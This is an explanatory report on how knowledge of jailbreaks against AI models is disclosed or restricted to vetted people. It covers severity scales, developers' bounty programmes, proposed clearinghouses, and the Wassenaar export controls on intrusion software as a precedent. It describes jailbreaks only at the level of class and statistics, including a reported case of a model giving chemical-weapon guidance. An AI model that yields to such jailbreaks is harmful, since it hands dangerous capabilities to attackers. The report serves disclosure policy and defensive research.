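# Restricting knowledge of attacks on AI models to vetted professionals, and how similar restrictions have worked elsewhere

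## What counts as attack knowledge about AI models, and what restricting it involves

Attack knowledge about an AI model is information that helps someone defeat the model's safeguards. It ranges from the fact that a weakness exists to text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Researchers produce a lot of it because they test safeguards by trying to break them, and when they succeed, they must decide who may see the details. One option is vetted access, which means releasing the details only to people whose identity, affiliation and purpose have been checked. Governments, companies and scientists have tried similar restrictions on hacking tools, unfixed software flaws and biological research.

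### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests they consider dangerous, such as requests for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer anyway. Training alone does not stop jailbreaks, so developers of the most capable models add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous.

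Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of a jailbreak found in its Claude Fable 5 model, describes three grades. A minor jailbreak lets through requests that the classifier blocks only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Universal jailbreaks still turn up in leading models. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it.

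### The ladder of detail

Anyone who finds a jailbreak can describe it at five levels of detail: that a flaw exists, its general class, the method for producing the attack, a prompt that works, and the harmful output obtained with it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. They then had to decide how much of this detail to publish in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

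| Level of detail | What a reader learns | Who may see it, in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That a given model has a weakness | Everyone: an overall grade for each model, and how far its safety falls under attack |
| Class | The broad kind of attack and the kind of harm | Everyone, but only as averages across models |
| Method | How to build the attack | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
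| Working prompt | Text that is ready to use | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| Harmful output | What the model wrote | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could then name the class of attack, but it is unclear whether they could publish the method. People arguably learn most from the method, whether they want to build a defence or another attack. CNAS's scale of how far a jailbreak has spread lists an openly published technique separately from an openly published prompt, and ranks the prompt as worse.

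The last level differs from the others because usable instructions for a weapon stay dangerous whatever happens to the model that produced them, while a prompt loses its value once the developer blocks it.

A jailbreak's severity rating can also depend on whether the technique is secret. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. This score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and highest if the technique is public, so a leak can raise the jailbreak's overall rating.

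### How these flaws differ from software bugs

Researchers have argued for decades about the disclosure of software flaws. Much of the debate about jailbreaks draws on that argument, though the two cases are only partly comparable.

Unlike an exploit for a software bug, which usually works whenever the conditions are right, a jailbreak works only some of the time. It may still be worth restricting, because an attacker can try again. In the MLCommons tests, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of harmful requests put plainly, and to 18.65% of the same requests after a jailbreak had transformed them. About four in five jailbreak attempts failed, and three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. But the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers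 got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067).

A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong it is on the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the most transferable attack succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. Someone who finds a jailbreak has to report it to each affected developer separately, because organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry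 body, do have a private channel for jailbreak information, described in its *Progress Update*. Even after one company fixes a jailbreak, publishing it can still put another company's customers at risk.

Fixing a weakness in an AI model is less precise than fixing one in software. When Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Software patches rarely have this kind of side effect. Retraining can also be slow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a revision, intended to let more harmless questions through, that took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the system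 and checked the result.

How fast developers could fix jailbreaks if they tried is disputed. Google has said that the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. An older experiment, *Rapid Response* (2024), gives their view some support. Retraining a guard model on a few examples of a jailbreak also cut the success of related attacks, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Those examples are themselves jailbreak prompts, so defenders may need the level of detail that is most dangerous to publish.

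Vulnerabilities in open-weight models may be impossible to repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers cannot recall the weights once they are released, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same two points in arguing that countries share an interest in managing the misuse of such models. Someone who can remove a model's safeguards has little need of a jailbreak, so the better reason for caution about jailbreaks of open models is probably that those attacks may also work on closed ones.

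### Three positions on release

Full disclosure means publishing the details of an attack at once, without waiting for a fix. The case for it rests largely on how developers treat private reports, which are easier to ignore than public ones. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Open prompts also let other researchers replicate a result, and the academic benchmark JailbreakBench requires them from anyone who submits an attack. Full disclosure also tells users that a safeguard is weaker than they had assumed, although revealing only that the flaw exists would be enough for that.

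Some open-source maintainers have more recently argued for faster disclosure of ordinary bugs that researchers find with the help of AI. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that the system of keeping reports private for at most 90 days was "bursting at the seams" because so many were arriving. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any bug that a language model had found, which would make secrecy pointless. Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same discussion that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers seemed to agree. Whether the same is true of jailbreaks depends on how easily a second person would find the same one.

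Coordinated disclosure delays publication. The finder of a flaw tells the developer privately, both keep quiet for an agreed period (the embargo), and then the finder publishes. The developer gets time to work on a fix but cannot suppress the finding. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such arrangements for software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would notify all affected developers at the same time. British government agencies have shown interest in applying software practice to AI safeguards, but warn that sorting through the reports could be costly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. It is less clear what the embargo should wait for, since no single patch fully fixes the problem and, where several companies are affected,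 the slowest may end up setting the date.

The third position is to keep the details among vetted people indefinitely. The best argument for it is that publication is irreversible. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as final and judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. If fixes are partial and some of the affected models cannot be fixed, an embargo has no natural end. Their other motive was that developers can train their models on published test prompts, which raises the models' scores without making them more robust.

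Some developers already impose a cruder form of indefinite secrecy through the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) attached to their reward programmes for jailbreak finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these contracts do more for the developers' reputations than for public safety, partly because it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one is allowed to warn a second affected company. A vetted-access scheme avoids this objection only if qualified outsiders can gain access in practice.

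A researcher can decide separately whether and when to disclose each part of a finding. For example, they might announce today that a flaw exists, describe its class after an embargo, and never publish the attack prompt.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge which position suits which case. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. OpenAI had held back its largest versions in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Researchers who favoured open release borrowed arguments from software security. They said that attackers would build their own model regardless, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was a poor protection anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether these arguments also hold for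 AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether attackers would otherwise discover the knowledge or hear it from each other, and on whether they could use it. Publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on the level of detail published. A scientific insight mainly helps capable groups that would not quite have reached it themselves, while ready-made code helps people with hardly any skill. Publication helps defenders if they did not already know of the problem, if more people then work on it, and if an effective solution exists that is easy to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that some other group will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole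 field to make.

Disclosure of software flaws does well by these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gains little. Disclosure of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s is at the opposite extreme, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. An intermediate case is a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

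Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI is less like software than AI researchers assumed, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection is of limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade it and checking every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. The defenders were also often large technology companies that would probably have found the relevant insight without publication. Leaving aside the wider benefits of open science, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

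Their examples were tools such as text generators, and jailbreaks fit the argument imperfectly. A developer that runs its own model can change the classifier centrally, which is more like fixing a website than changing how people answer the telephone. But the fix is incomplete, other companies' models may be open to the same attack, and a finished prompt takes almost no skill to use. It is hardest to judge whether attackers would find the jailbreak anyway. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave (their article does not specify which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. When jailbreaks are that plentiful, hiding one prompt achieves very little. Restriction makes more sense for an attack that took specialists months to find and that a novice could use in minutes.

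### The steps of a vetted-access scheme

A scheme that restricts attack knowledge to vetted people has six steps.

1. Choose what the scheme covers. For each category of harm, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, whether the content has any lawful use, whether information is the thing attackers lack, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would hand the decision to a committee with outside members, who sign a public log entry stating that a restriction exists and what kind of material it covers.

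2. Set levels. Navaie proposes four: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted third parties, and delayed release, where researchers announce the restriction now and publish the material once the risk has fallen. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests finer gradations for a new class of software exploit, from a discreet warning to the owner of a vulnerable system up to working code.

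3. Check applicants. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how safely models handle biomedical requests, requires applicants for its withheld prompts to state their research purpose, intended use, institutional affiliation and plan for handling the data. Confirming that the answers are true is a separate and harder job.

4. Release under terms. Recipients of the *BioDisclose* material agree not to pass it on, not to use it to enhance a model's capabilities, and not to reproduce sensitive content in public. They may get only the smallest portion that their research needs.

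5. Watch for leaks. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, makes access to its unredacted material time-limited, logged and watermarked. A watermark can help to trace a copied file to the person who received it, but it is not much use against someone who explains the method in their own words.

6. Let the restriction expire. Navaie would refuse approval to any restriction that lacks a date or condition for review. Outsiders could challenge one that had outlived its date, and a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision, would then look at it again.

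## How AI developers restrict jailbreak findings today

AI developers already run parts of such a scheme, but they mainly vet the people who supply jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may join their biology jailbreak programmes and require secrecy from participants. Neither programme lets qualified outsiders read what others have found.

### Anthropic's biology bounty, from application to payment

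Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks that get its models to give detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive, and its public terms do not list its selection criteria. Successful applicants sign an NDA and receive an invitation through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounty programmes. They must open their Claude account with an email alias from HackerOne, which presumably helps Anthropic tell authorised testers from real attackers.

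Each tester then gets free use of a model protected by the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic also shares a set of harmful biology questions, and the tester has to find a general technique that makes the model answer them in detail. Testers can submit a report at any time. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic alone decides what earns a reward, and the public terms don't include an appeal process.

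Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal anything else, including the questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants, and any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Secrecy about the questions is easy to defend, since they point to the biological information that Anthropic most wants to protect. Secrecy about fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify. There is some reason to withhold the prompt, because the technique might still work on another company's model or suggest a variant that gets past the fix. There is much less reason to stop the finder from saying, a year later, that Claude once had a certain kind of weakness. The terms restrict both disclosures equally and set no end date for the secrecy.

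Anthropic does not accept the same limits. It may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit, so it can warn a competitor about a jailbreak when the finder may not be free to. The ban on disclosing jailbreaks that have been fixed was still in place in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted it.

They also wrote that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak. That is probably too strong for Anthropic, which in January 2026 had an open form for reporting universal biology jailbreaks, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In May, its security policy also gave an email address for jailbreak reports. Anthropic promised no reward for reports made either way.

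### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's programme began as a temporary contest. In July 2025, its *Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, cut the questions to five and required the prompt to work in a fresh conversation without setting off the moderation system. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July. The company said it would tell its researchers about later changes in scope.

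Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI also invites people from its own list of vetted biology testers. Everyone who joins signs an NDA, which under the April terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under the same terms, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first successful tester, so someone who later found an equally good jailbreak could earn nothing and still be bound by the NDA.

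### Looser terms for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks differently. In the summer of 2026, it opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of such jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports.

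The terms resemble those Anthropic already had for ordinary security flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws elsewhere. In its security bounty policy of May 2026, the company also asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets itself no deadline for confirming. If Anthropic applied this condition to cyber jailbreaks, it could delay publication for a long time without any NDA.

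| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants and invited testers | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| When the finder can publish | Only with consent, even after a fix | The NDA covers all findings | After agreeing the timing |
| Whether the finder can tell other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
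| Date of the terms | May 2026 | July 2026 (NDA wording from April) | August 2026 |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. The US government had restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible way to receive reports. They see no sign that the severity of the risk explains the difference.

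The subject matter may partly explain this, though. Software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. That is a good reason to keep a model's biological answers secret for longer than its hacking advice. It does not justify the same secrecy about the jailbreak technique, which a researcher could often describe without repeating any biology.

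### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in having a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google instead directs people to the feedback tools in its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. They received no acknowledgement after using a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content. The other tool was a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google states that a submission does not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to explain how the jailbreak worked, which a developer would need to know to fix it.

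Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the wider industry in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, taking 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by the research firm Gartner. They searched websites, bounty platforms and search engines for each company's policy on reporting flaws, and found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI. To check their method, two of the researchers separately classified 100 passages from those 48 policies, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also traced changes in the policies up to August 2025.

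The other 96 companies, 36% of the total, had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% of all the companies mentioned AI flaws. The 18% figure may make the industry look more careless than it is, because many of the companies sell data-analysis tools, for which jailbreaks hardly matter. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. A company has more reason of its own to pay for reports of model extraction, which threatens its property, than for reports of jailbreaks, which mostly harm other people. Eleven policies is a small number, and Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of ten companies' private programmes, some of which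 may have covered jailbreaks.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary software security, where the victim is usually another customer whose data the attacker steals. It is a weak reason to exclude a jailbreak that gives the user instructions for a weapon, since the victims may never have used the product. The second reason describes the problem fairly, but developers can reduce a risk without eliminating it, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's classifier.

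Other companies gave similar reasons for excluding AI flaws more generally. Meta said that some "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI said that some "cannot be fixed directly". Both companies treated flaws as things a programmer finds, reproduces and removes, which suits software better than it suits language models.

### Who else sees the reports

Jailbreak reports reach people other than the finder and the affected developer through two arrangements. In the commercial one, Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, buys jailbreaks from researchers and sells customers early access to the reports, so they can start work on a defence before the public learns of the jailbreaks.

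0DIN later publishes short versions of some reports in its *Public Disclosures*. Each entry has a severity label, a test score and a few sentences on the kind of deception involved, but not the prompt. Readers learn the class of the attack and a little of the method. In one batch of ten entries, 0DIN had rated every jailbreak low in severity, so these entries may not show how it would handle a dangerous one.

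0DIN is also more open than Anthropic or OpenAI about how it grades jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a public scale from 0 to 10, based on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the resulting answers are. For one test on a biological weapon, an answer must score at least 70% before 0DIN will accept the jailbreak for a bounty. Researchers can run their own results through the tests first. Public grading makes it harder for a company to play down a report, but it carries a risk in biology, because readers could infer some of what a dangerous answer should contain from the marking criteria.

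The other arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, which is based on an agreement between competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Access depends on membership rather than vetting, so independent researchers and smaller developers have none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to share jailbreak data routinely and to publish figures on how much they use the channel. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak that works on several models is reported to all the affected companies within a day, or at all.

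### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Restricting jailbreak findings by severity requires an agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership. Quartz (2026) reported that the work followed the dispute over Fable 5, which convinced Anthropic that the industry lacked a consistent way to judge jailbreaks. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic describes it as an early draft.

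The scale has four axes. Two concern what the attacker gains, and two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same thing | The model gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
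| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique still needs skill and effort to use it | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

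Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could have found it, so the attacker gains a great deal and the jailbreak counts as severe. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The attacker gains no capability, so the jailbreak is rated level 0, although the model does the same thing in all three cases.

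A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without anyone fixing it, because other tools catch up, which is a good reason to review restrictions regularly. The rating also depends on a comparison that outsiders may struggle to check. When Anthropic examined the jailbreak that Amazon had reported in Fable 5, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. By the scale's logic, the jailbreak gave attackers little or nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and outsiders would need the details of the report to test it.

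Discoverability causes a different problem, because keeping a jailbreak secret can by itself lower its rating. Two equally powerful jailbreaks can be rated at different levels if one finder posts the technique online and the other tells only Anthropic.

This makes some sense, since attackers cannot use a technique they don't know. But a government official who sees only the final level could not tell a weak jailbreak from a powerful one that a few people have promised not to discuss. A developer that wanted a lower rating would also have a reason to impose NDAs. Publishing the four scores separately would solve much of the problem. 0DIN's scale avoids it because none of its three factors depends on who knows about the jailbreak.

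The draft is also unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but confidential, because it earns full marks for being easy to find and zero for being confidential. Many jailbreaks could fit this description, given how many Barton-Cooper or Gleave found by combining public techniques. Full marks would probably be right, because an attacker can make the same discovery even if the reporter tells no one.

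### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers should not grade reports of attacks on their own products, since a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to underrate a successful attack. They want developers to publish their grading rubrics now and let people who report attacks appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take over the grading and accept reports year-round.

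Researchers would first pass a "know-your-customer" check, like the identity checks that banks run on new clients. They would sign an NDA that covered full prompts and harmful outputs but allowed them to tell governments and other affected developers. The clearinghouse would grade each report against a common rubric, with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. An embargo would then give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. When it ended, the finder could describe the work publicly and collect a bounty jointly funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

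Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long the embargo should last, beyond a "reasonable time to fix". It is also uncertain how much pressure the embargo would put on a slow developer. Embargoes on software flaws work partly because the finder may eventually publish everything, including details attackers can use. The jailbreak prompt would stay confidential even after the deadline, so the developer would mainly risk embarrassment. That might be enough for a company that cares about its safety record, but SpaceXAI's failure to follow up on Barton-Cooper's report suggests it would not be enough for all of them.

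The identity check may also deter some jailbreakers, since many currently post their findings on X and some may prefer to stay anonymous. The clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a similar, earlier proposal by researchers for a "Disclosure Coordination Center" for flaws that carry over from one AI system to another. The center would be a sort of public register of known flaws and developers' responses to them, with more emphasis on accountability than on confidentiality.

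Longpre and colleagues studied 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. A person who finds a flaw answers a few questions once, and the tool prepares a report for several recipients.

One of those recipients is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that reports arrive through VINCE, the centre's system for handling software flaws. Specialists review each report and, if they think it deserves action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also list the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and issue a public note about it. These steps help warn everyone who has built a product on a flawed model, but CERT/CC would have to decide how much a note about a dangerous jailbreak could safely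 contain.

FLARE-AI was still a demo in the summer of 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. No developer has to join, so companies that ignore reports today could continue to do so.

The US government has meanwhile set up its own clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention jailbreaks. It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies and willing companies. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and help distribute the patches.

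The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it coordinates the repair of flaws but cannot order a company to fix one. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the sensitive information that companies sent in. That protection matters because Gold Eagle collects unfixed flaws. A month later, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. If someone uses a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a bank's software, Gold Eagle can handle the flaw, but the order gives it no role in reporting the jailbreak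 to the model's developer.

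## Deciding what to restrict: the export controls on intrusion software

A scheme for restricting attack knowledge needs a definition that covers the dangerous material but not the material defenders need. Forty-one governments agreed on such a definition for hacking tools in December 2013, because they wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their own work, and the governments amended it four years later.

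### Why governments acted

The governments belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products with military uses. Members agree on lists of goods to control, then each writes the controls into its own law and decides which exports to license. No member can veto another's exports (Ruohonen and Kimppa, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, 2019).

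The spyware controls followed the Arab uprisings of 2011, when archives from fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance technology. Anderson (2015) set out this history in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, written with the campaign groups Access (now Access Now), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and two others. They wrote that Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco had been accused of using commercial spyware against democracy activists, some of them in the United States. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the makers of one of the products, FinFisher, told secret police agencies that it could install itself covertly through weaknesses in how computers update their software. Britain and France proposed the new controls.

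### What the definition covered

Software counted as "intrusion software" if it met two conditions. First, it had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it had to extract data, alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that the program ran instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software for tracking one's own devices.

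The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, technology means information, such as technical data or expert assistance. In a 2015 report for Access, *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson applied these rules to products on the market, including those of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company.

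| Item | Example | Covered by the 2013 controls, in Anderson's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware on the victim's device | FinFisher's FinSpy, Hacking Team's RCS | No, this is the intrusion software itself |
| Software for operating the spyware | FinSpy Agent, RCS Console | Yes |
| Equipment for planting it | FinFly ISP, Network Injector Appliance | Yes |
| Information for developing it | Technical help with a spyware product | Yes |
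| Publicly available tools for testing defences | Metasploit | No, a general exemption applies |
| Private research into flaws | Searching for weaknesses in a system | No |

The controls cover the console but not the spyware itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, written soon after the agreement, explains why, based on what people involved in the drafting said. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly exchange samples of malicious software, and controlling the samples would have hindered this. Privacy International also understood that the controls would not cover reports of flaws or zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about.

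Just Security accepted that this was the intention but doubted that the text achieved it. It questioned whether a security auditor's hidden program differs from the code that installs or communicates with it. If the two are parts of the same tool, exempting only one doesn't help the auditor much.

### How the technology clause reached ordinary research

The clause on technology caused the most trouble for researchers because it restricted knowledge. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, had to apply it. BIS's draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register in May 2015, interpreted technology for developing intrusion software to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

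Suppose that an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software and wants to report it privately.

1. The researcher writes a short program to prove that the flaw is serious. The program gets past the computer's protections and runs instructions of the researcher's choosing, so it meets the definition of intrusion software. The controls do not cover the program itself.

2. The researcher also explains how the program defeats the protections and how reliably it works, which helps the company judge how urgent the flaw is. In guidance on the draft, BIS gave a similar example of controlled technology: data for creating an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures".

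3. The researcher sends the explanation only to the company, so that attackers do not see it before there is a fix. The exemption for published information therefore does not apply.

4. The company is in Germany, so sending the email counts as an export. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada.

5. BIS considers the application. Under the draft, it would start from a presumption of refusal for anything that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities". The draft did not define this phrase, and it is unclear whether BIS would have applied it to a written report, but an unfixed flaw is exactly what the researcher is reporting.

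BIS repeatedly said that it would not control a proof of concept, the short program in step 1. This exemption was of limited help, because a company usually needs the explanation as well. The exemption also weakened the case for the control, because a skilled reader can work out the technique from the program. Anderson and the co-signing groups called it futile to restrict the explanation while releasing the program.

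They also had a more basic objection, that no technical description of the information can distinguish reporting a flaw from selling it, because the two differ mainly in the buyer and the contract. A researcher who sells a flaw to an exploit broker, a company that resells such flaws, usually hands over source code and a full written description, which is much the same package someone would send to Microsoft to report the flaw. Emails leaked from Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that the brokers' material was not very different from an ordinary report of a serious flaw.

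### Whether the definition was too broad

Anderson argued in a report for Access that the 2013 controls were narrow. Governments buy products such as FinFisher from specialised companies, which install and update them and train the customer's staff. Few people outside police and intelligence work have a legitimate use for these products. Anderson thought the definition did not cover the trade in exploits, and urged officials not to stretch it that far. Privacy International also supported export controls on surveillance technology, and promised to campaign against any control on legitimate security tools.

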